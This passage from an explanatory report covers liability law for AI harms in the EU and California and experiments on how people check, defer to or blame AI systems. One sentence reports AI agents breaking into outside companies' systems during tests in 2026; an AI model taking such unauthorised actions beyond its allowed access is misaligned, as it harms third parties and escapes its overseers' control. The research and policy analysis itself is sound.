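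American law is also an obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of at least ten times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is exactly ten times the compensation. California does not let companies insure against punitive damages. Weil recognises that some of his proposal may need legislation.

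The most common objection to any form of strict liability is that it discourages innovation, which can happen in the model. Suppose the system brings patients €10 million of benefit a year and the firm makes €2.5 million from it before paying for safety. Under negligence, the firm spends €2 million on the precaution and keeps €0.5 million. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay €1 million for the remaining accidents, so it makes a loss and withdraws a system that does far more good than harm. The objection is strong when most of a product's benefits go to people who don't pay for it, as with some medical tools, but weak when the owner collects most of the benefit. A government that wants to support a useful product can also subsidise it directly instead of making injured people do so.

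### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Many ordinary business insurance policies never mentioned AI, leaving courts to decide whether they covered it. During 2025 American insurers began to exclude it explicitly. Verisk, whose standard wordings many of them use, prepared optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own. Insurers worried most about many losses at once. They can pay several hundred million dollars for one company's mistake, but a fault in a model that thousands of customers rely on can produce thousands of claims on the same day.

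Other insurers saw demand for AI cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses when AI tools perform worse than in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in San Francisco, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits, which is roughly the arrangement that follows from the model.

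European insurers also had a new statute to consider. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (June 2026), by the law firm Jones Day, reported that insurers were already building higher expected litigation costs into their premiums and tightening their conditions, but gave no figures. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Reed Smith, advised companies to check their policies for exclusions and for gaps in cover for software, lost data and psychological injury. A company whose policy excludes AI again has to pay from its own assets, and if these are small, the third row of the table applies.

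### The EU Product Liability Directive

Since 1985, European manufacturers have had to pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It was unclear whether this rule covered software until the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) included software in the definition of a product. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), an Austrian consultant's guide for small businesses, explains that the rule applies whether the software runs on the customer's computer, inside a device or in the cloud, and that AI providers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

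Victims have to prove a defect but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard leaves much undecided for a system that everybody knows will sometimes be wrong. Whether the skin-cancer model that misclassifies 60 patients in every 1,000 is defective depends on what a court thinks patients are entitled to expect of it. In deciding that, the court could come close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care.

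Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it released the product, but it loses that defence if the defect lies in software, an update or a missing safety update that is still within its control. The maker of Matthias's lift could not defend itself by showing that the lift was safe when delivered if it could still update the lift.

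Several parties may be liable for the same injury. They include the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component, the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU, and anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it. Each can be liable for the full compensation, and they divide it among themselves afterwards. Software companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms of use, which removes one of Nissenbaum's barriers for harms the Directive covers.

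The manufacturer is also liable for the full harm even if someone else contributed to it. If a defective diagnostic system misses a tumour and the doctor who checks its result misses it too, the patient can recover full compensation from the manufacturer. This rule gives some protection to overseers in Elish's moral crumple zone, because the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the overseer, though it may still try to recover a share from the hospital under national law.

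#### Evidence and presumptions

Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier in two ways that matter for opaque systems.

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a developer could not comply by handing over millions of lines of logs. According to Reed Smith, the Belgian government has acknowledged that this goes beyond its existing rules on producing documents.

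Courts must also presume certain things unless the defendant disproves them:

- They presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- They presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
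- They presume either or both if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" of proof, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that what they are trying to prove is likely.

The last of these was written for cases like AI. It requires the claimant to show first that a defect or a causal link is likely. Jones Day therefore overstates the rule when it warns that makers of complex products will have to prove them safe before the claimant has proved any defect. It reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as a reversal of the burden of proof in practice, which is also an overstatement. But nobody yet knows what counts as an excessive difficulty. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts. This would let more claimants qualify.

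In the model's terms, these rules raise the share of cases that victims can prove. If they raised it from 40% to 60%, the firm in the example would start taking the precaution.

Under one potentially important defence, manufacturers escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer might argue this about some strange behaviour of a large model. But the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a developer that skipped an available test could hardly use it. States may opt out of the defence. Finland plans to continue without it, while Germany and Sweden have kept it for most products.

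#### What it does not cover

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used purely for work, and the loss of private data. They can also claim for money lost as a result of such damage, but not for other financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that handle payments. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not if it only loses the customer's money. JPMorgan leaves losses from its agent with the client.

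That excludes many decisions that AI systems help make, such as refusing a loan, rejecting a job applicant or stopping a benefit. A person turned down because of a defective scoring model has usually lost only money or an opportunity.

#### The deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December. Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day notes that a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules.

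By August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had taken no public steps. Covington (2025), another law firm, listed the same three states as finished in its survey, updated on 17 August. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, as Januschewsky reports. At least four of the 27 states had therefore finished by early December, and perhaps more, since the Netherlands and Slovakia also expected to finish in the autumn. Austria's justice ministry sent out a draft in October, but parliament still had no government bill on 4 December.

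Delay in writing the Directive into national law matters because a directive binds states, and a victim generally cannot enforce it directly against a company. Someone injured by a new AI product in a state that has missed the deadline will have to sue under the old national law, which courts must read in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows. The victim may also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

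### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover claims that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including those against deployers and those for financial loss or discrimination where national law allows them. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output.

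The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. A job applicant who wants to sue an employer over a biased screening tool therefore depends on national rules of proof, which differ between member states.

AI liability came up again after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members asked for a new liability law in a parliamentary debate on 22 October. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative, and the manufacturer pays. The Product Liability Directive already treats AI like a phone charger when it causes physical injuries, so her comparison doesn't show that a further law is needed. She had a stronger case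 for asking that the new law cover testing and development, because the Directive applies to products on the market or in service and compensates only individuals. A company hacked by somebody else's experimental agent therefore can't claim compensation under it.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also said repeatedly that month that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Act can prevent harm and lead to fines, but the fines do not go to victims. The two laws work together in one respect, because a victim who shows that a product broke one of the Act's safety requirements may benefit from the presumption of a defect.

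The division does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Jahangir that the German centre-right member Axel Voss is among those who see gaps in the law. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### California's AB 316

California made a much smaller change with AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and has been in force since January 2026. The section bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm the plaintiff alleges. It covers a hospital that uses AI software as well as the company that sold it.

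When the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined the bill, no defendant was known to have won with that argument. The committee cited one attempt, by Air Canada, which called its chatbot a separate legal entity and lost before a Canadian tribunal.

TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. They said defendants would need such evidence to address causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The enacted text, recorded in the AI law archive AGORA as *California AB 316* (2025), expressly lets defendants raise all three, along with every other defence.

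If an AI agent in a Californian clinic changes a patient's prescription and the patient falls ill, the clinic may not argue that nobody is liable because the agent acted by itself. It may still argue that the illness had another cause, that no reasonable clinic would have expected the agent to alter prescriptions, or that the developer or the nurse was more at fault. The foreseeability argument is close to Matthias's and can still defeat a negligence claim if the court accepts it. The nurse is also more exposed than under the European rule, because California lets the defendant introduce evidence of her share of the fault.

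Under the law, plaintiffs still have to prove everything they had to prove before. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* presents the law as a framework for encouraging responsible AI. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, described it more modestly to the committee, saying that it rules out one bad argument and does not make any case easier to prove. Since defendants were not winning with that argument anyway, the law probably does very little to change what careful companies do. It may save plaintiffs some years of litigation over whether an AI system can be to blame.

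### Where public bodies are shielded

Many of the systems in this field belong to governments, which are often harder to sue than companies.

The European Directive largely does not cover public bodies' use of AI. A benefits office that builds its own fraud model counts as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. But a product is placed on the market or put into service only if this happens "in the course of a commercial activity", and paying benefits is hardly a commercial activity. It is less clear whether a public hospital that charges fees meets this condition. If the benefits office bought the model, a claimant could sue the seller, but the Directive does not compensate for purely financial loss such as a stopped payment. The claim would fail unless the claimant had also suffered a harm that the Directive covers, such as medically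 recognised depression.

Other laws may help. EU data protection law applies to public authorities and gives people a right to compensation for unlawful use of their data. States have their own rules on official wrongdoing, though these often require fault. In Germany the state pays for a breach of official duty only if an official acted intentionally or negligently. In England an unlawful decision does not by itself entitle anyone to damages.

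In the United States, people can sue the federal government only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many negligence claims but excludes those based on decisions that involve policy discretion. An agency's choice to buy a fraud model, or to set its cut-off score, could well fall under that exclusion. The exclusion does not cover an employee's failure to follow a mandatory rule, as the Supreme Court held in 1988 in a case about a polio vaccine. An agency that orders its staff to read every file before stopping a payment is therefore easier to sue when they don't, which gives agencies an unfortunate incentive to keep such orders vague.

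The Act also excludes strict liability and punitive damages, so neither of Weil's main tools could be used against a federal agency. In California, public bodies are liable only where a statute provides for it, and they too are exempt from punitive damages. Under AB 316, a Californian agency that is sued may not defend itself by blaming its AI, but it keeps any immunity it has, which is a separate defence.

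Contractors sometimes share the protection. Under another 1988 Supreme Court decision, a company that builds military equipment to precise specifications approved by the government can escape liability for the design if it warned of the dangers it knew about. Courts have disagreed about how far this defense extends beyond the military. If it covered fraud models, both the agency and the developer could be immune, the agency because it had made a policy choice and the developer because it had followed the agency's instructions.

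Abolishing immunity would help claimants, since an appeal seldom brings compensation. It is less certain to make agencies more careful, because the model assumes a defendant that wants to keep its money. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that governments respond to political incentives rather than financial ones. Taxpayers would pay the damages, and the official who skipped the €2 million precaution might have moved to another department by then.

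## Experiments on people who check AI decisions

Organisations that can be held liable for harm often try to prevent it by having a person check the AI system's output. Psychologists have tested how well people check automated systems since the 1990s, usually by giving them a machine's advice, making some of it wrong on purpose, and counting how many mistakes the people miss.

### Students and pilots in flight simulators

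The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, working with NASA, distinguished two ways a checker can fail. In an error of omission, the checker misses a problem because the machine did not signal it. In an error of commission, the checker follows the machine's instruction although better information contradicts it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, while following a moving target with a joystick. Half the students had a monitoring aid that signalled events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments never were. The aid failed to signal six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

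On six other events, the aid recommended the wrong response while the gauges or the map showed the right one. Students followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of the six. Only one student never followed it, and nearly a quarter followed it every time. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was 94% on each count.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. This is why organisations don't simply remove automation that causes errors of this kind.

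In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less bias than students who were not accountable. Having to answer for something else, such as speed, did not reduce it. A caseworker whose manager asks only how many files she closed is in much the same position as the students who answered for speed, even if her name is on every decision.

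Accountability had less effect on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights in *Automation Bias* and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. They reported in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) that students and pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more. But careful people may also be more likely to feel accountable, so an employer cannot assume that making staff feel accountable would make them check more.

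A later experiment gave 52 students an aid for telling friend from enemy in simulated combat. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, except those who were accountable, according to *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins notes that much of the research on accountability concerned people dealing with other people, and doubts that all of it applies to modern automation.

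### Advice that fits a prejudice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, on decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, 605 citizens followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias. Their test differs from Skitka's, and people who defer too much to any adviser, human or machine, would show no automation bias on it.

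In the second experiment, with 904 citizens, the teacher's ethnic background also varied. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal.

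Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave officers a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these can correct a system's errors that look wrong to them, but they will miss errors they would have made themselves.

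The largest of these experiments came from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants came from a group of 528 real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money, so the researchers knew how each had performed.

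About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" model whose inputs included gender and nationality. It rated men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. The rest had advice from a "fair" model without those two inputs. The researchers told the professionals which kind of model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

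Even with this warning, the professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one and rated it as equally fair. They followed neither very closely. When a model rated one applicant above the other by the largest margin its scale allowed, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This small influence still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, and this preference disappeared with the fair model. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference version of the study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the generic model turned this preference for women into one for men. The results chapter of the full report, however, says that the generic model's bias mostly offset the professionals' own,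 and describes a reversal only among male professionals. Both versions report that the generic model's advice made Italians less likely to be chosen.

The professionals gained nothing from either model, although they would have earned more by obeying it:

| Average result | No AI | Generic model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: repaid on a loan of 100, professionals' choices | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
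| Lending: same, if they had always followed the model | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: sums done by the recruit, professionals' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: same, if they had always followed the model | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

The rows for following the model probably overstate how well it performs, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people. The direction of the difference still matters. The professionals' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, so they stood to earn more by following the discriminatory model than the fair one. Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that they face a similar pressure in their jobs. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI system.

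Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, meaning that they tended to reject a machine's advice even when it was better than their own judgement. The professionals' earnings fit that conclusion, but they were not good overseers, because they ignored most of the useful advice and still let some of the discrimination through.

### Doctors given wrong advice

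Deference was much stronger in a 2023 study of mammography by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. All the radiologists saw suggestions, so the study doesn't show how many of their mistakes they would have made unaided.

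A language model can also give a doctor fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this risk, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the experimenters had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the model.

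According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical AI, the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The gap was 18.3 points for the diagnosis doctors ranked first. Patel attributes the whole drop to exposure to AI, but both groups had AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. If unaided doctors would have scored 78%, for example, good advice added about 7 points and bad advice took away about 7. The trial had no unaided group against which to measure each effect.

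The experiment is still relevant even though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models make fewer mistakes. The experimenters wrote the errors themselves to test whether doctors notice a plausible mistake when one appears, and a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

### How a checker can reduce accuracy

A checker who catches errors can still make an office's decisions worse overall, because she will also overturn some correct outputs. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 60 are wrong. A checker catches 36 of the 60, which would be a good result by the standards of these experiments. She also overturns 5% of the 940 correct ones, or 47. The office ends up with 71 wrong decisions (the 24 errors she missed plus the 47 she introduced), 11 more than if it had accepted every recommendation.

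To make fewer errors than the system alone, she would have to overturn fewer than 36 of the 940 correct recommendations, or 3.8%. Improving on the system gets harder as it becomes more accurate. If only 10 in 1,000 recommendations were wrong and she still caught 60% of the errors, she would have to overturn fewer than 6 of the 990 correct ones, or 0.6%.

Overall accuracy is not always the right measure. In the benefits office described earlier, wrongly stopping an honest household's income may do far more harm than missing a fraud. A checker there may be worth having even if she lowers accuracy by reversing many correct fraud flags to rescue a few honest families.

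This arithmetic fits the combined results of 106 experiments, which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, similarly reports that human involvement tends to make AI's results less accurate where AI exceeds human expertise.

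### Green's argument against oversight policies

In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, published a review of 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that these policies have two flaws, and that the first leads to the second.

Policies that require people to check AI decisions have two flaws. First, people cannot do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, reject good advice and bring in their own biases. Second, the policies nevertheless make faulty and controversial systems acceptable. When critics object that a risk score is unreliable, the agency can reply that an official makes the final decision. This weakens the objection, and the agency keeps using the score without making it more reliable. The official may also end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures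 they had little control over.

Green wants agencies to show first that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the oversight they propose works. He thinks the public should then be able to review this justification and approve or reject it before the agency adopts the system. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the official and let the algorithm decide.

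In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argued that people should monitor AI only in uses where there is proof that human monitoring prevents harm. He criticised the Act for ignoring human error in supervision. The final text mentions automation bias but doesn't require the proof Walter wanted.

The experiments support Green's first point as a warning but not as a universal rule, because students checked better when they had to account for accuracy, and Dutch civil servants did not favour an algorithm over an expert. None of the experiments tests Green's second point, which is about politics. Researchers would have to show that the presence of a human checker leads agencies to buy systems they would otherwise have rejected, or leads critics to relent. That seems likely, given how often officials offer human review as a reassurance, but it remains an inference.

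Collecting the evidence Green demands is easier than it sounds. Airport security services already project false images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. A benefits office could add 50 files with known errors to a caseworker's queue, making sure that no real claimant is affected. If she caught 30, her true detection rate would probably lie between 46% and 74%. The estimate is rough, but most organisations could learn less from a policy stating that a human reviews every case. The office would also have to check how often she overturned correct outputs.

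### Designs that improve checking

One way to keep a machine's advice from shaping people's judgement is to make them decide before they see it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and related designs in 2021 with 199 people, who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make a choice first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

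A 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues is less favourable. Radiologists who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Deciding first didn't slow them down, but it didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, a change like this could raise both the number of errors caught (36) and the number of correct outputs overturned (47). The change is worth making when the system is inaccurate or the checker is skilled.

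Training has had mixed results. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka's group taught students about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced errors of commission but not omission, which makes sense, since people can learn to verify an instruction but have nothing to verify when the machine gives none. Adding a second student to the crew reduced neither kind of error. In the Pakistan trial, 20 hours of AI literacy training did not make doctors immune to bad advice. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial couldn't test whether it helped.

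Other remedies concern the job rather than the person. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a signature on every file counts for nothing in itself. Their conditions for success fall into two groups:

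- **Monitoring:** the overseer has the relevant information in time, can notice the signs of trouble in it, and interprets them correctly.
- **Intervening:** she has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an effective action is available at a cost in time and effort that she can bear.

If one condition is missing, the others cannot make up for it. A radiologist may be able to spot a haemorrhage that an AI system has missed on a brain scan and know how to correct the report, but if the queue leaves her only 20 seconds per scan, she may not look closely enough to notice it. Giving her the power to overrule the system would not help. Extra time would also not help a clerk who needs her manager's permission to depart from a score. Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly, the same problem seen in the students who answered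 for speed.

The framework divides oversight into three layers. A radiologist corrects individual reports as they arrive, developers or safety officers look for patterns across many reports, and compliance officers enforce the rules. This answers part of Green's criticism, because someone in the second layer can have the system retrained or withdrawn, which a person reading single cases usually can't. It would also have helped in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Anyone with all the recruiters' choices could have counted them and seen that the group as a whole was turning down more Italians, which no recruiter could tell from 12 choices.

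Adding people can also weaken responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the checking to the other. They have tried the framework on four example uses, including air traffic control and insulin delivery, to see whether it helps people plan oversight. These examples do not yet show that organisations which meet the framework's conditions have fewer accidents, although the conditions are a sensible response to what went wrong in the experiments.

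All these designs try to improve the professional's judgement. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on oversight usually neglects the person affected by the decision, and whether she can understand and question it. A claimant knows whether she received a payment recorded in the system, but a caseworker may not, even with the best possible interface. An appeal can therefore catch errors that no checker could, if the claimant learns about the decision in time.

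### Laboratory tasks and real work

The stakes in these experiments were low. The bankers and recruiters earned about €4 to €6 on average for taking part, and the patients in the Pakistani trial were fictional. People may check more carefully when a mistake could kill someone or make them lose their licence. But volunteers who know researchers are watching may concentrate better for an hour than a tired employee does at the end of a shift.

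The AI's errors were also unusually common in these experiments. Dratsch's radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases. If a system errs once in 100 cases, a caseworker who checks 50 a day would see an error about every two days. People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did. Experiments with frequent errors therefore probably overestimate how well people catch rare ones at work.

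Skitka's students also knew that their instruments were always right, and the experimenters knew which advice was wrong. Staff in a welfare or personnel office may have no such instrument. They may not know the system's error rate, or it may change with an update, and nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that without such feedback they could not tell whether they or the model had been right.

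Most of the experiments score each decision separately, whereas employees work with the same system for months. They may learn where it fails, or stop checking after a long run of correct outputs. They can ask colleagues, and their managers notice if they disagree with the system too often. All of this affects how often professionals overrule AI at work, and a session of 12 choices or six patients cannot reproduce these conditions.

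## Experiments on blame and on delegating to AI

Psychologists study whom people hold responsible when a checker misses an AI system's mistake and somebody is hurt. They give volunteers a short invented case, known as a vignette, and ask them to rate the people in it. The researchers vary a detail between groups, such as whether a person or a machine made the error, and compare the average ratings. Other experiments test whether people behave worse when they hand a task to an AI system than when they do it themselves.

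### Drivers and automated cars

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with two drivers. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver watches and intervenes if the first makes a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. In every case the car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

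In some cases only the secondary driver erred, by steering into a pedestrian whom the car would otherwise have missed. Participants blamed that driver far more than the other, and whether that driver was human made no reliable difference. In other cases both drivers erred. The primary driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian, and the secondary driver did not intervene. Participants then blamed the human more than the machine, whichever was steering. In the first experiment, with 786 people, the gap was 17 points.

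The machine's rating depended on its partner. It was 68 when two machines shared the driving and both erred, but only 57 when the machine made the same mistake as primary driver with a human as secondary driver. An overseer's position is much like that of the human secondary driver, so the result gives some support to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

The effect went in the same direction in all five experiments, but its size varied widely. It was 17 points out of 100 in the first two experiments and 11 when participants read something that looked like a newspaper article. In the largest experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it was 2.6 points, which would be unlikely to decide a lawsuit.

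Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers when both drivers made mistakes, and suggested that national regulation might have to set safety standards. In 2025, however, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal Autopilot crash, even though it assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to the company.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

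Legal scholars had predicted that doctors would risk liability by following unusual advice from an AI system, because malpractice law favours customary treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this prediction in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

In the vignette, a doctor treats a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor either accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient comes to harm. The analysis covered 1,356 American adults, who each read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

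In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,358 German adults, 248 German doctors and a new American sample. German courts have no juries in such cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the doctors' opinions may be a better guide to liability there than the public's.

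| Average rating (7 = most reasonable) | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | High dose, as AI advised | High dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 experiment, support from the AI system raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. A doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the system's advice was therefore rated higher than one who gave the standard dose against its advice. The scholars had predicted roughly the opposite.

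The later results are weaker. Among Americans in 2023, the system's support raised ratings by 0.42 points, about a third as much as before, and doctors who rejected unusual advice were rated no worse than those who accepted it, within the margin of error. In all four groups, the doctor who gave the high dose against the system's advice got the lowest rating. A doctor who ignored a human colleague would probably also be rated lowest. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so neither can show that participants gave special weight to AI.

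Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 mock jurors whether a radiologist was liable for missing a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) summarises the experiment, which appeared in the journal NEJM AI. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the brain case. When the vignette did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the system had found it.

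The researchers told some participants how often the system misses an abnormality in scans it clears. Where both the system and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein says hearing error rates also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted the system. He suspects that people otherwise assume AI is always right.

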